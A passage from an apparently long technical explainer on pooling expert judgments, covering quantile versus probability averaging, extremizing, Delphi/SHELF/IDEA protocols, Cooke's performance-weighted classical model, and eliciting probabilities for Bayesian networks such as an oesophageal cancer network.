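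Experts' own ranges are usually too narrow, and averaging their quantiles produces a range that is also too narrow. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports results for the 33 professional studies whose experts mostly failed the test of statistical accuracy. The quantile average failed the test at the 5% level in 18 of these studies, and at the 0.1% level in 9 of those.

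Cooke later extended the comparison to 49 studies, including those 33. The quantile average failed at the 5% level in 28 of them, while the equally weighted average of the distributions failed in only 2, even though only 26% of the 530 experts passed individually. Disagreement among the experts widened the pooled ranges enough to make up for much of their overconfidence. However, the pooled ranges were much less informative, with an average information score of 0.49 compared with 1.03 for the quantile average. An analyst who has scored the experts on calibration questions can try to do better by weighting them unequally.

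*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* argues for averaging quantiles, using professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Economic forecasters mostly work from the same published figures, so their differences may be closer to random noise, which an average should remove. Cooke also accepts the method for interpolation. If experts have estimated how far a pollutant spreads sideways at 10 and 20 km downwind, averaging the quantiles gives a sensible distribution for 15 km. The two original distributions describe the spread at different points, so the gap between them isn't a disagreement.

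### Extremizing

An average always lies between the lowest and the highest answer, but the combined evidence can justify an answer outside that range. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one of the coins at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it that comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If both saw the same flip, the right combined probability is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1, and the right probability is 4/5. The analyst can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

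Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 0.5, for instance by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 2 turns 2/3 into 4/5, which is correct for two forecasters with independent evidence. The same factor would turn the pooled 0.92 from the earlier example into 0.993. If the forecasters' evidence partly overlaps, the right factor is smaller.

Satopää and colleagues cite several studies in which extremizing improved forecasts, including forecasts of international events. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds that random errors push the arithmetic average towards 0.5, because an expert whose probability should be near 0 or 1 can err further towards 0.5 than away from it. But *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that teams of superforecasters,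 the best performers in a forecasting tournament, often need little or no extremizing. They already share their information, so extremizing would count that information twice.

Extremizing can also go badly wrong with rare events. Suppose 4% of coughing patients have pneumonia, and two physicians each notice a different, independent sign in the same patient. Each sign alone raises the risk to 10%, so each physician says 10%. Together, the signs raise it to about 23%, but pushing 10% away from 50% with a factor of 2 lowers it to about 1%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes extremizing as a push away from the prior, which here is the 4% base rate. Pushing 10% away from 4% correctly raises the estimate.

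The experts also have to be well calibrated. Tammet and colleagues derive the correction for experts who exaggerate. If two experts with independent evidence start from even odds and both report twice the log-odds their evidence supports, the right extremizing factor is 1, so the plain average of their log-odds is correct. Because overconfidence is common among experts, an analyst shouldn't extremize without past forecasts from similar experts to set the factor.

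### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Experts in a Delphi study answer each round separately, and between rounds a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers. After the last round, the analyst pools the answers. The method originally aimed at consensus, but Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that modern versions often don't. They also cite reviews in which the answers converged without becoming more accurate, and suggest that the summaries help only if they include the experts' reasons. Researchers have also run Delphi rounds with language models in place of people.

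Keeping experts apart makes misunderstandings harder to correct. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi study with probability distributions failed. According to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the experts received detailed instructions by email, but their answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not understood them.

SHELF relies on a meeting, usually of four to eight experts. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes a one-day workshop in 2014 where five experts estimated how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of the evidence. Each expert then privately wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a median and quartiles. When experts set their range, the facilitator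 asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside it. If they would believe this, they should widen the range.

The facilitator then reveals all the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences, referring to the dossier where possible. At the end, the group agrees on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. Experts who still disagree can keep their own views and need only agree on how much weight such an observer would give to each view.

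IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first study the question and answer it privately, giving a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate. They then see one another's answers and discuss the differences in person or online, with a facilitator. Each expert then gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the analyst pools the second estimates. IDEA allows more open discussion than Delphi, but unlike in SHELF, the group doesn't have to agree on an answer.

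### Whether discussion adds knowledge or conformity

The main worry about discussion is that experts will move towards the group without learning anything. Junior experts may defer to senior ones, a forceful person may dominate, and a group that wants consensus may end up overconfident. Delphi keeps the experts anonymous throughout, while IDEA makes only the second estimate anonymous. SHELF has the experts commit to private judgements first, and its guidance is to avoid inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member. But SHELF's final judgement is public, so the method depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to draw out quiet members and stop others from repeating themselves, since the same argument from two people shouldn't count as two arguments.

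The largest before-and-after comparison here comes from Hanea and colleagues. Over four years, 150 participants used IDEA in a forecasting tournament, in groups of about ten, and answered 155 questions about world events. Most participants who changed their estimates had better average Brier scores after the discussion. Their ranges also narrowed, meaning they were more confident. No control group answered twice without a discussion, so a second attempt alone might have produced some of the gain.

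Better individual scores after discussion are only weak evidence that the experts did more than conform. Suppose the experts who said 0.60 and 0.99 talk, learn nothing and both settle on 0.795. Their average Brier score improves by 0.038 whether or not the event happens, because each of them now gives the pooled forecast. A better test is whether the pooled forecast improves after discussion, since it stays the same if everyone just moves to the average.

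Hanea and colleagues also found that the correlation between participants' answers within groups was effectively the same before and after discussion. It should have increased if participants had simply copied one another. Participants who posted more comments and shared or read more material had better Brier scores, although they may have been better forecasters to begin with.

The increase in confidence is less reassuring. Among participants who had answered at least 20 questions, the more confident ones were not significantly more accurate. More active participants didn't give significantly narrower ranges, so Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became more confident from seeing the others' ranges rather than from the discussion. This looks more like conformity than learning, which is a reason to test the ranges again after a discussion.

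Discussion can also reveal that experts have understood a question differently. The surgeons who estimated the risk of death without being told the time period might have noticed the problem if they had compared answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that pooled answers were almost always better than individual ones, and that discussion removed ambiguous wording and improved the judgements further.

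Structured discussion probably helps, but it isn't clear which protocol is best. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* says that a proper comparison would require randomly assigning many real experts to different protocols, on many questions whose answers later became known. Nobody has considered this practical. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for groups whose members seek status or guard information.

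### What the pooled number hides

When experts still disagree, Delphi and IDEA combine their judgments with a pooling formula. If the analyst averages distributions, the disagreement makes the combined distribution wider, but an average of single probabilities doesn't show it. IDEA therefore also records the differences for decision-makers. In SHELF, the disagreement should make the impartial observer less certain, and the written record gives the arguments without naming who made them.

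*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* asks whose probability a pooled number represents. No expert in the first example believes the pooled value, 0.795. This may not matter much for a question of fact, because an analyst can still test the pooled number against outcomes.

Disagreement about aims is harder to resolve by averaging, because there is no true value for the average to approach. Suppose half of a clinic's physicians think a missed case of pneumonia is as bad as 4 needless X-rays, and the other half say 14. The average is 9, which none of them chose, and it sets the threshold for an X-ray at a 10% risk of pneumonia. A patient with a 15% risk then gets an X-ray, although half of the physicians wanted a threshold of 20%.

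The result also depends on what the analyst averages. The two groups' thresholds are 0.2 and 0.067, which average 0.133. A patient with a 12% risk gets an X-ray if the analyst averages the costs, but not if the analyst averages the thresholds.

The choice of formula also affects how much power each person has. A geometric average gives each person a veto, which is risky for questions of fact because one overconfident expert can rule out something that might happen. For questions about aims, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* presents the veto as protection for members who detest an outcome. Deciding whether they should have that protection is a value judgment.

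Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* presents IDEA as a way to answer "questions about facts". Discussion can still help with aims, for example if the physicians who said 4 had underestimated how long patients stay in hospital after a late diagnosis. If they still say 4 after learning this, the clinic has to decide whose priorities to follow, and reporting only the 9 would hide that decision.

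## Weighting experts by tested performance

Equal weighting gives an expert whose ranges usually contain the true value the same influence as one whose ranges mostly miss it. Cooke's classical model instead uses performance weighting, which means testing the experts and giving more weight to those who do better. The test is usually 10 to 15 calibration questions, which the experts answer in the same three-quantile format as the questions of interest.

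Good calibration questions are hard to find. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer to ask for predictions in the same field that can be checked soon after the elicitation. If the analyst wants to know what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, the experts could estimate recent shares that an official report will publish next month. Analysts usually substitute past values from unpublished reports, and sometimes they have to use a related topic. When a parasite had just appeared in a new species of oyster, analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the same species. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, add that the questions should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that no expert could form a reasonable judgement.

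### Scoring the ranges

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert's probabilities are right. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that the analyst observes on N calibration questions s₁ to s₄. *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* measures the gap between them with the statistic

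2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where an empty bin adds nothing. The statistic is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For an expert whose probabilities are right, and with enough unrelated questions, it follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (3 and not 4 because the shares have to add up to 1). The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the chance that such a variable would be at least as large as the observed statistic.

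TU Delft's *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores*, from an online course, has a fictional example in which a supermarket asks three experts about the eating habits of Dutch adults. A table gives each expert's 5% quantile, median and 95% quantile.

| Question | True value | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat fruit daily (%) | 50 | 44, 46, 49 | 30, 40, 55 | 38, 47, 55 |
| Eat fast food less than once a month (%) | 7 | 9, 12, 15 | 1, 15, 20 | 2, 8, 17 |
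| Calories eaten, compared with ten years ago (%) | 108 | 102, 106, 110 | 60, 80, 95 | 91, 99, 106 |
| Milk per year (litres) | 66 | 55, 59, 64 | 53, 70, 80 | 58, 68, 75 |
| Meat in six months (kg) | 24 | 28, 31, 35 | 10, 19, 30 | 26, 35, 43 |

Expert 1 gives the narrowest range on every question and might impress a client most. But two of the five true values fall below Expert 1's ranges and two fall above them, so the shares are (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.4). The statistic is

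2 × 5 × [0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05)] = 10 × [0.832 − 0.162 + 0.832] = 15.0

and the statistical accuracy is about 0.002. Expert 2's ranges are three to five times as wide on most questions and miss only the calories. The shares are (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which gives a statistic of 1.83 and a statistical accuracy of 0.61.

The test also detects ranges that are off-centre. Suppose an expert answers ten questions and every true value falls between the median and the 95% quantile. All ten ranges contain the true value, but the statistic is 16.0 and the statistical accuracy is about 0.001, because an expert with accurate medians would hardly ever underestimate ten quantities in a row. The test is much worse at detecting ranges that are too wide. If the ten true values are split evenly above and below the medians and all fall within the ranges, the statistical accuracy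 is 0.55 however wide the ranges are.

The classical model therefore has a second score for information, meaning how concentrated the expert's probabilities are. The analyst measures this against the span of the experts' answers and the true value, again extended by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this span that the expert's four bins cover, the information score is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

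averaged over the questions. For the fruit question, the span runs from 27.5 to 57.5%. Expert 1 puts 90% of the probability into a sixth of it, between 44 and 49%, and scores 1.33. Expert 2 spreads the same 90% over most of the span and scores 0.04. This score doesn't depend on the true value being inside the range, so an expert could raise it just by giving very narrow ranges.

### From scores to weights

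An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the statistical accuracy reaches a cutoff, α:

weight = statistical accuracy × information if statistical accuracy ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1, then uses them to average the experts' distributions. The information scores below come from TU Delft's *3.2.3 Computing the Combined score (2)*. The weights use no cutoff and come from TU Delft's *3.7.2 The calibration score of the DM (1)*.

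| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shares | 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Statistic | 15.0 | 1.83 | 3.45 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Information | 1.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Weight | 0.008 | 0.418 | 0.574 |

Expert 1 has by far the highest information score but gets less than 1% of the weight. Expert 3 gets more than Expert 2 because both have acceptable statistical accuracy and Expert 3's ranges are narrower. Cooke (2022) says in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that the product should work this way. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than 3, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude. Narrower ranges can therefore give one expert more weight than another of similar accuracy, but they can't make up for repeatedly missing the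 true value.

The cutoff makes the weight a proper score when there are many questions, so experts gain nothing by misstating their quantiles. The theory doesn't determine the cutoff α, and Cooke lists three ways to choose it. The analyst can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05, which would remove Expert 1 from the example, or set α low enough to keep everyone. The third way, optimization, is to try different cutoffs, score each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff whose pool scores best. Optimization typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

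In the TU Delft example, performance weighting doesn't help. On the same test, the pooled ranges have a statistical accuracy of 0.41 with performance weights and 0.74 with equal weights, and they are about equally wide. The difference comes from the calorie question, where only Expert 1's range contained the true value of 108. Equal weighting gives Expert 1 a third of the weight, which pulls the pooled range up far enough to include that value. Five questions are too few to separate skill from luck. Even ten allow only a coarse distinction, since the analyst expects just half a true value in each of the outer bins. Cooke defends using ten on the grounds that experts differ so much that a coarse distinction is enough. In the 33 professional studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

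### Results in professional studies

Those 33 studies had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. Colson and Cooke compared performance and equal weighting on the combined score, which is the pool's statistical accuracy times its information. Performance weighting won in 32 of the 33, and its combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. In Cooke's later count, it won in 53 of 58 studies. But these comparisons favour performance weighting because they are in-sample, meaning that they use the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

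A fair test needs questions that played no part in setting the weights. The questions of interest would be ideal, but their true values rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and tested the pool on the other 20%. They averaged the results over every possible choice of test questions, which for a study with ten questions means 45 pairs. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.001. The typical advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

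All of this gain comes from information. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pool was about twice as informative as the equally weighted one, but its statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found the same pattern in 49 studies, including these 33. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of them, with an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 compared with 0.54. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, so neither pool was far off. Doubling the information roughly halves the width of a 90% range. Many users would accept a small loss of accuracy for that, but a user who mainly fears surprises, such as a regulator setting a safety margin, might not.

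The combined score also calls for caution because there are only two test questions. A pool whose range misses one of them still gets a statistical accuracy of about 0.19, so ranges that are somewhat too narrow lose little on accuracy but get the full benefit on information. Colson and Cooke reply that the weakness of the test affects both methods equally. They also report other splits. With half of the questions held back, performance weighting won in 22 of the 33 studies, which has a probability of 0.04 if there is no real difference. This result also favours performance weighting, but it is weaker evidence, partly because the weights then depend on fewer questions.

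The advantage of performance weighting varied greatly between studies. On the held-out questions, performance weighting scored less than half as well as equal weighting in a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, and more than seven times as well in a study of flight crew errors. The best predictor of the advantage was the statistical accuracy of the best expert. Where at least one expert passed the test at the 5% level, performance weighting typically scored 1.54 times as well as equal weighting, compared with 1.14 times in the other studies. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions didn't predict the advantage.

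The weights can be unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0% to 100%. The validation therefore supports the method in general more than the weights in any one study.

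For users who want only a single best estimate, most of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to predict the true values of 570 calibration questions. The simplest was to average the experts' medians. The other two pooled the experts' whole distributions, with either equal or performance-based weights, and took the median of the pool. The simple average's typical error was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. So pooling whole distributions cut the error by about a third, and performance weights cut the remaining error by roughly 12%. In one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

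### The case for equal weights

In 2008, Robert Clemen became the first researcher to ask how well performance weighting does on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested the pool on the removed question. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant, since a fair coin lands heads at least 9 times in 14 about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting when they extended the test to 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended it again to 40.

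Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts have the same weight and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. Removing one tail leaves more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of tails falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Removing a head lowers the probability of heads to 0.32 in the same way, so the removed outcome always gets a probability below 50%.

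This example is extreme because the tosses are exactly balanced and neither expert is better than the other, so any departure from equal weights is a mistake. It shows that Clemen's test can be biased against performance weighting, but not how biased it was in the 14 real studies. Holding back 20% of the questions at once could cause some of the same bias, but performance weighting still did better in that comparison.

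In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made the more fundamental objection that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so difficult to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise. The scores measure something narrower than expertise. Someone who knows little about a field but recognizes this can achieve excellent statistical accuracy by giving wide ranges. The information score lowers that person's weight, but only by a modest factor. The calibration questions might also require different knowledge from the questions of interest, and splitting the calibration questions into two sets can't test for that.

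*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) responds that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation made no use of the extensive public data on experts' performance. In their rejoinder, Bolger and Rowe ask for experimental evidence instead. They have a point, because nobody in the professional studies randomly assigned similar panels to different weighting methods and then waited for the answers to the questions of interest. But the data count against the strong claim that unequal weights bring no benefit, at least for users who value narrower ranges.

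Equal weights are practical because they need no calibration questions. Hemming and colleagues added performance weights to an elicitation with 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, and concluded that the weights can improve the pooled judgements but that this can't be guaranteed in advance. They think calibration questions are mainly useful for validation, because the analyst can score both the equally weighted and performance-weighted pools and use whichever does better. This seems the most defensible use of the method, since even an analyst who ends up with equal weights learns how well the panel's ranges matched the known answers.

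### The random expert test

Another defense of equal weights is that the experts in a panel don't really differ in ability. On this view, an expert who did badly on the calibration questions was tired or unlucky with a few questions, and would do as well as the others next time. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis and test it by shuffling answers among the experts.

With a panel of 15 experts and 10 calibration questions, the analyst randomly assigns the 15 answers to each question to 15 imaginary experts, one to each, so that every imaginary expert has 10 answers from a mixture of real people. The analyst scores the imaginary experts and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the differences between the real experts' scores were due to luck, the original panel's scores should look like those of a typical shuffled panel.

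Shuffling tends to spread misses more evenly among the experts. Suppose one of two experts misses once in ten questions and the other misses seven times. On the simplified test, which only counts misses from 90% ranges, their scores are about 0.65 and nearly 0, so the average is about 0.33. If shuffling gives each imaginary expert four misses, both score about 0.01. A panel whose experts really differ should therefore have a higher average statistical accuracy than its shuffled versions.

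The average was above the shuffled median in 42 of the 49 studies, compared with about half expected by chance. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with two or three expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis may still be true in about a fifth of the panels. In Cooke's update to 58 studies, the estimate is between a fifth and a quarter. For those panels, equal weights work just as well.

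This is strong evidence that most panels contain better and worse judges of uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues also argue that equal weighting could be at least as good as performance weighting only if the hypothesis were true, so rejecting the hypothesis also rejects equal weighting. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ even when ten questions are too few to estimate the differences well, and badly estimated weights can do worse than equal ones. The comparisons on held-out questions are therefore still necessary.

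### Newer tests

The result depends partly on how the analyst measures performance. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures to 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies, and used the other measures to test the weights that each one produced. Four of the five favoured performance weighting on statistical accuracy. The fifth, the continuously ranked probability score, is popular for forecasts but failed to detect important biases. Cooke attributes this to the way the score lets narrow ranges compensate for misses. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An expert who spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 rules out 30% of the outcomes, and one who spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 rules out 60%, but both get the same expected score.

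The test of statistical accuracy uses a chi-square distribution, which applies only if the calibration questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) points out that they often aren't. In one study, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions of the world. An unexpected worldwide rise in attacks that year could make an expert with sound ranges miss several true values at once. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%.

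Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although these figures depend on assumptions about which questions are related. Correcting for this raised one expert's score on oil and economic growth from 0.011 to 0.107, from a clear fail to a pass. On the political violence panel, all 15 experts had scored below 0.001, and most still scored very low after the correction. Across 45 published studies, 75% of the experts fail the usual test. If each set of questions carried only as much information as half that number of independent ones, 53% would still fail. So related questions may explain part of experts' apparent overconfidence, but probably not most of it. An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing varied questions, which helps more than adding similar ones.

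The correction made the scores easier to interpret but didn't improve the pooled forecasts. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions and tested the pools on new questions. Without an optimized cutoff for excluding experts, performance weights did 13 to 19% better than equal weights. With one, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and the results ranged from 6% better to 1% worse. This is only a simulation, but it suggests keeping more of the experts instead of searching for the cutoff that performs best on the calibration questions.

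*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tests a simpler form of performance weighting on panels of language models. Each model got a weight proportional to the geometric average of the probabilities it had assigned to the right answers on calibration questions in the same subject. With three similarly strong models, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 93.9% with equal weights to 94.0%, and on a harder version of the test from 86.0% to 88.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, accuracy on the harder version rose more, from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best model alone scored 88.0%. As with human panels, the weights help most when the experts differ in quality, and much of the benefit comes from finding the best ones.

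### Calibration questions for values

Value weights have no true answers to test them against, and it would be a mistake to weight experts' value judgments by their scores on factual questions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task carries over to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at stating quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities depend on each other, even though both tasks concern matters of fact. Suppose the clinic's physicians are again split between counting a missed case as 4 needless X-rays and as 14, and those who say 14 get 90% of the weight because of their statistical accuracy. The average rises from 9 to 13, and the threshold for an X-ray falls from 10% to about 7%. A patient with an 8% risk now gets an X-ray because some physicians are better at estimating frequencies, which has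 nothing to do with how bad a missed case is.

An analyst can still test how well physicians know the consequences of a late diagnosis. But doing well on the test doesn't show that a physician has a better claim to decide how much those consequences matter.

The analyst can also check each physician's answers for consistency. A physician who says 9 should want an X-ray for a patient with a 12% risk and not for one with an 8% risk. If the physician's choices on described patients don't fit the stated number, then the number, the choices, or both don't express what the physician wants. Two physicians can both pass this check and still disagree completely, so the analyst can use it to decide whose answers to ask about again, but not whose values should count for more.

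Sometimes the analyst can turn a question of value into a question of fact by asking experts to estimate what other people value. If the clinic decides that its patients' priorities should set the threshold, physicians can estimate how many needless X-rays the typical patient would accept to avoid one missed case. The analyst can survey patients to answer some of these questions, then use the answers to score and weight the physicians as usual. Calibration questions can't test the clinic's decision to follow its patients' priorities.

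## Building a Bayesian network from elicited numbers

An AI component often needs many probabilities that fit together. A Bayesian network combines them with arrows, which usually run from causes to effects, and a table for each variable. Suppose a clinic's network has three yes-or-no variables: pneumonia, heart failure and crackles in the lungs. Both diseases can cause crackles, so an arrow runs from each to crackles. The missing arrow between the diseases means having one doesn't make the other more or less likely.

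In this invented example, a specialist says that 4% of the clinic's coughing patients have pneumonia and 10% have heart failure. The crackles node needs a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of crackles for every combination of their causes. Multiplication gives the last two columns below.

| Pneumonia | Heart failure | Probability of crackles | Patients per 1,000 | Of these, with crackles |
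|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5% | 864 | 43 |
| no | yes | 34% | 96 | 33 |
| yes | no | 62% | 36 | 22 |
| yes | yes | 73% | 4 | 3 |

Of the 101 patients with crackles, 25 have pneumonia, so a patient with crackles has a 25% risk. If the physician also knows that the patient has heart failure, only the second and fourth rows apply, and 3 of the 36 patients in those rows have pneumonia, or 8%. The risk falls because heart failure already explains the crackles. With a threshold of 10%, a patient with crackles gets an X-ray, but one who is also known to have heart failure doesn't.

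The specialist never had to estimate the 25% or the 8%, and the analyst could take the 4% from the clinic's records.

The difficulty is the size of the tables. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes needs 2^k probabilities, which means 4 for two causes, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Variables with more than two values need even more. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) includes a table for household food security that has 48 entries for only three causes.

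### The noisy-OR shortcut

The main remedy is the noisy-OR, a formula that computes the whole table from one number per cause. This number is the cause's strength, the probability that it produces the effect by itself:

P(effect) = 1 − the product of (1 − strength) over the causes present

Suppose pneumonia has a strength of 0.6 and heart failure 0.3. Pneumonia produces no crackles in 40% of the patients who have it, and heart failure produces none in 70%. In patients with both diseases, neither produces crackles in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of cases, so 72% have crackles.

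Some patients have crackles without either disease, so the analyst adds a leak, which acts like another cause that is always present. With a leak of 0.05, the probability for patients with both diseases becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 73%, and the same three numbers reproduce the other rows of the table above. Ten causes need ten strengths and a leak, or 11 numbers instead of 1,024. Renooij (2001) notes in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* that the count becomes linear in the number of causes instead of exponential.

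In return, the analyst has to assume that each cause can produce the effect alone and that no cause makes another more or less effective. These assumptions can be badly wrong. *Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) uses a teaching example in which a patient with a brain tumour, a raised calcium level or both has an 80% chance of falling into a coma, compared with 5% for a patient with neither. A noisy-OR fitted to the probabilities for each cause alone would give a patient with both a 96% chance.

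An analyst can ask the expert whether the assumption holds. Oniśko (2007), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Human Experts for Building Bayesian Network Models*, describes such questions for HEPAR II, a network of 70 variables for diagnosing liver disease. To check the causes of nausea, she asked the expert to imagine two patients taking a drug that can harm the liver, one of whom abuses alcohol. If the drug is much more likely to affect the drinker, the noisy-OR doesn't fit. The expert identified 25 variables that it fit and gave the 189 numbers for them in about four hours.

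The leak was hard to elicit because the expert tended to think of hospital patients rather than the general population. The same confusion affected other numbers. She first put the probability of a harmless liver condition in men under 30 at 0.8, and changed it to 0.1 once the population was clear. Oniśko then asked such questions about a tram carrying 100 people, such as how many of them would abuse alcohol.

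Other methods fill in a table from some of its rows. Barons and colleagues tested InterBeta, which takes the expert's answers for the best and worst combinations of causes and interpolates the rest, using weights for how much each cause matters. They already had full tables from five experts on food security and ten on pollinating insects, and the interpolated values agreed well with these. However, they derived the weights from the full tables, and the agreement might be weaker if experts had to state the weights directly. Agreement with an expert's own table also doesn't show that the table is right.

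### The oesophageal cancer network

The best-documented network built from elicited numbers comes from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which treated about 80 patients a year for cancer of the oesophagus. Physicians chose treatments by a standard protocol based on a few factors, and about a quarter of the patients had complications of varying severity. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes the network, which was meant to help physicians tailor treatment to each patient. It has over 70 variables and more than 4,000 probabilities.

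Two of the institute's physicians, both co-authors, helped to draw the arrows over 11 interviews of two to four hours. The numbers were much harder to obtain. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, so the hospital had too few records to estimate thousands of probabilities. Published studies often gave probabilities in the wrong direction. A study might state, for example, that 70% of patients with the cancer smoke, while the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer.

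Van der Gaag and colleagues spent over a year, on and off, trying standard elicitation methods without success. When the physicians marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks attractively. They found mathematical notation confusing, and they couldn't picture 100 patients with a rare combination of features. Gambles were slow and unpleasant, as Witteman and Renooij also reported.

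The method that worked paired each question, written in plain words, with Witteman and Renooij's probability scale, which is marked with both words and numbers. One question described a patient with a polypoid tumour (one that grows outward from the wall) less than 5 cm long, and asked how likely it was that the tumour had reached the muscle layer of the oesophagus but gone no further. The physicians spread out all the sheets for one distribution on a table, discussed them and marked an agreed answer. They started with the easiest probabilities and divided the remaining probability among the others. In five interviews of about two hours each, they completed the part of the network that determines the cancer's stage. This part has 39 variables and 900 probabilities. The analysts spent about ten hours preparing for each interview.

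### Trends

The physicians didn't assess all 900 probabilities directly. After giving the distribution for polypoid tumours, they said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same length were "10% worse off". Van der Gaag and colleagues call such a statement a trend. After consulting the physicians, they took this one to mean that for 10% of the patients at each depth of invasion, the tumour would have invaded one level deeper if it had been ulcerating.

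Suppose the physicians give these probabilities for polypoid tumours, where T1 is the shallowest level and T4 the deepest:

| Depth | Polypoid | Moved out | Moved in | Ulcerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 20% | 2% | – | 18% |
| T2 | 40% | 4% | 2% | 38% |
| T3 | 30% | 3% | 4% | 31% |
| T4 | 10% | – | 3% | 13% |

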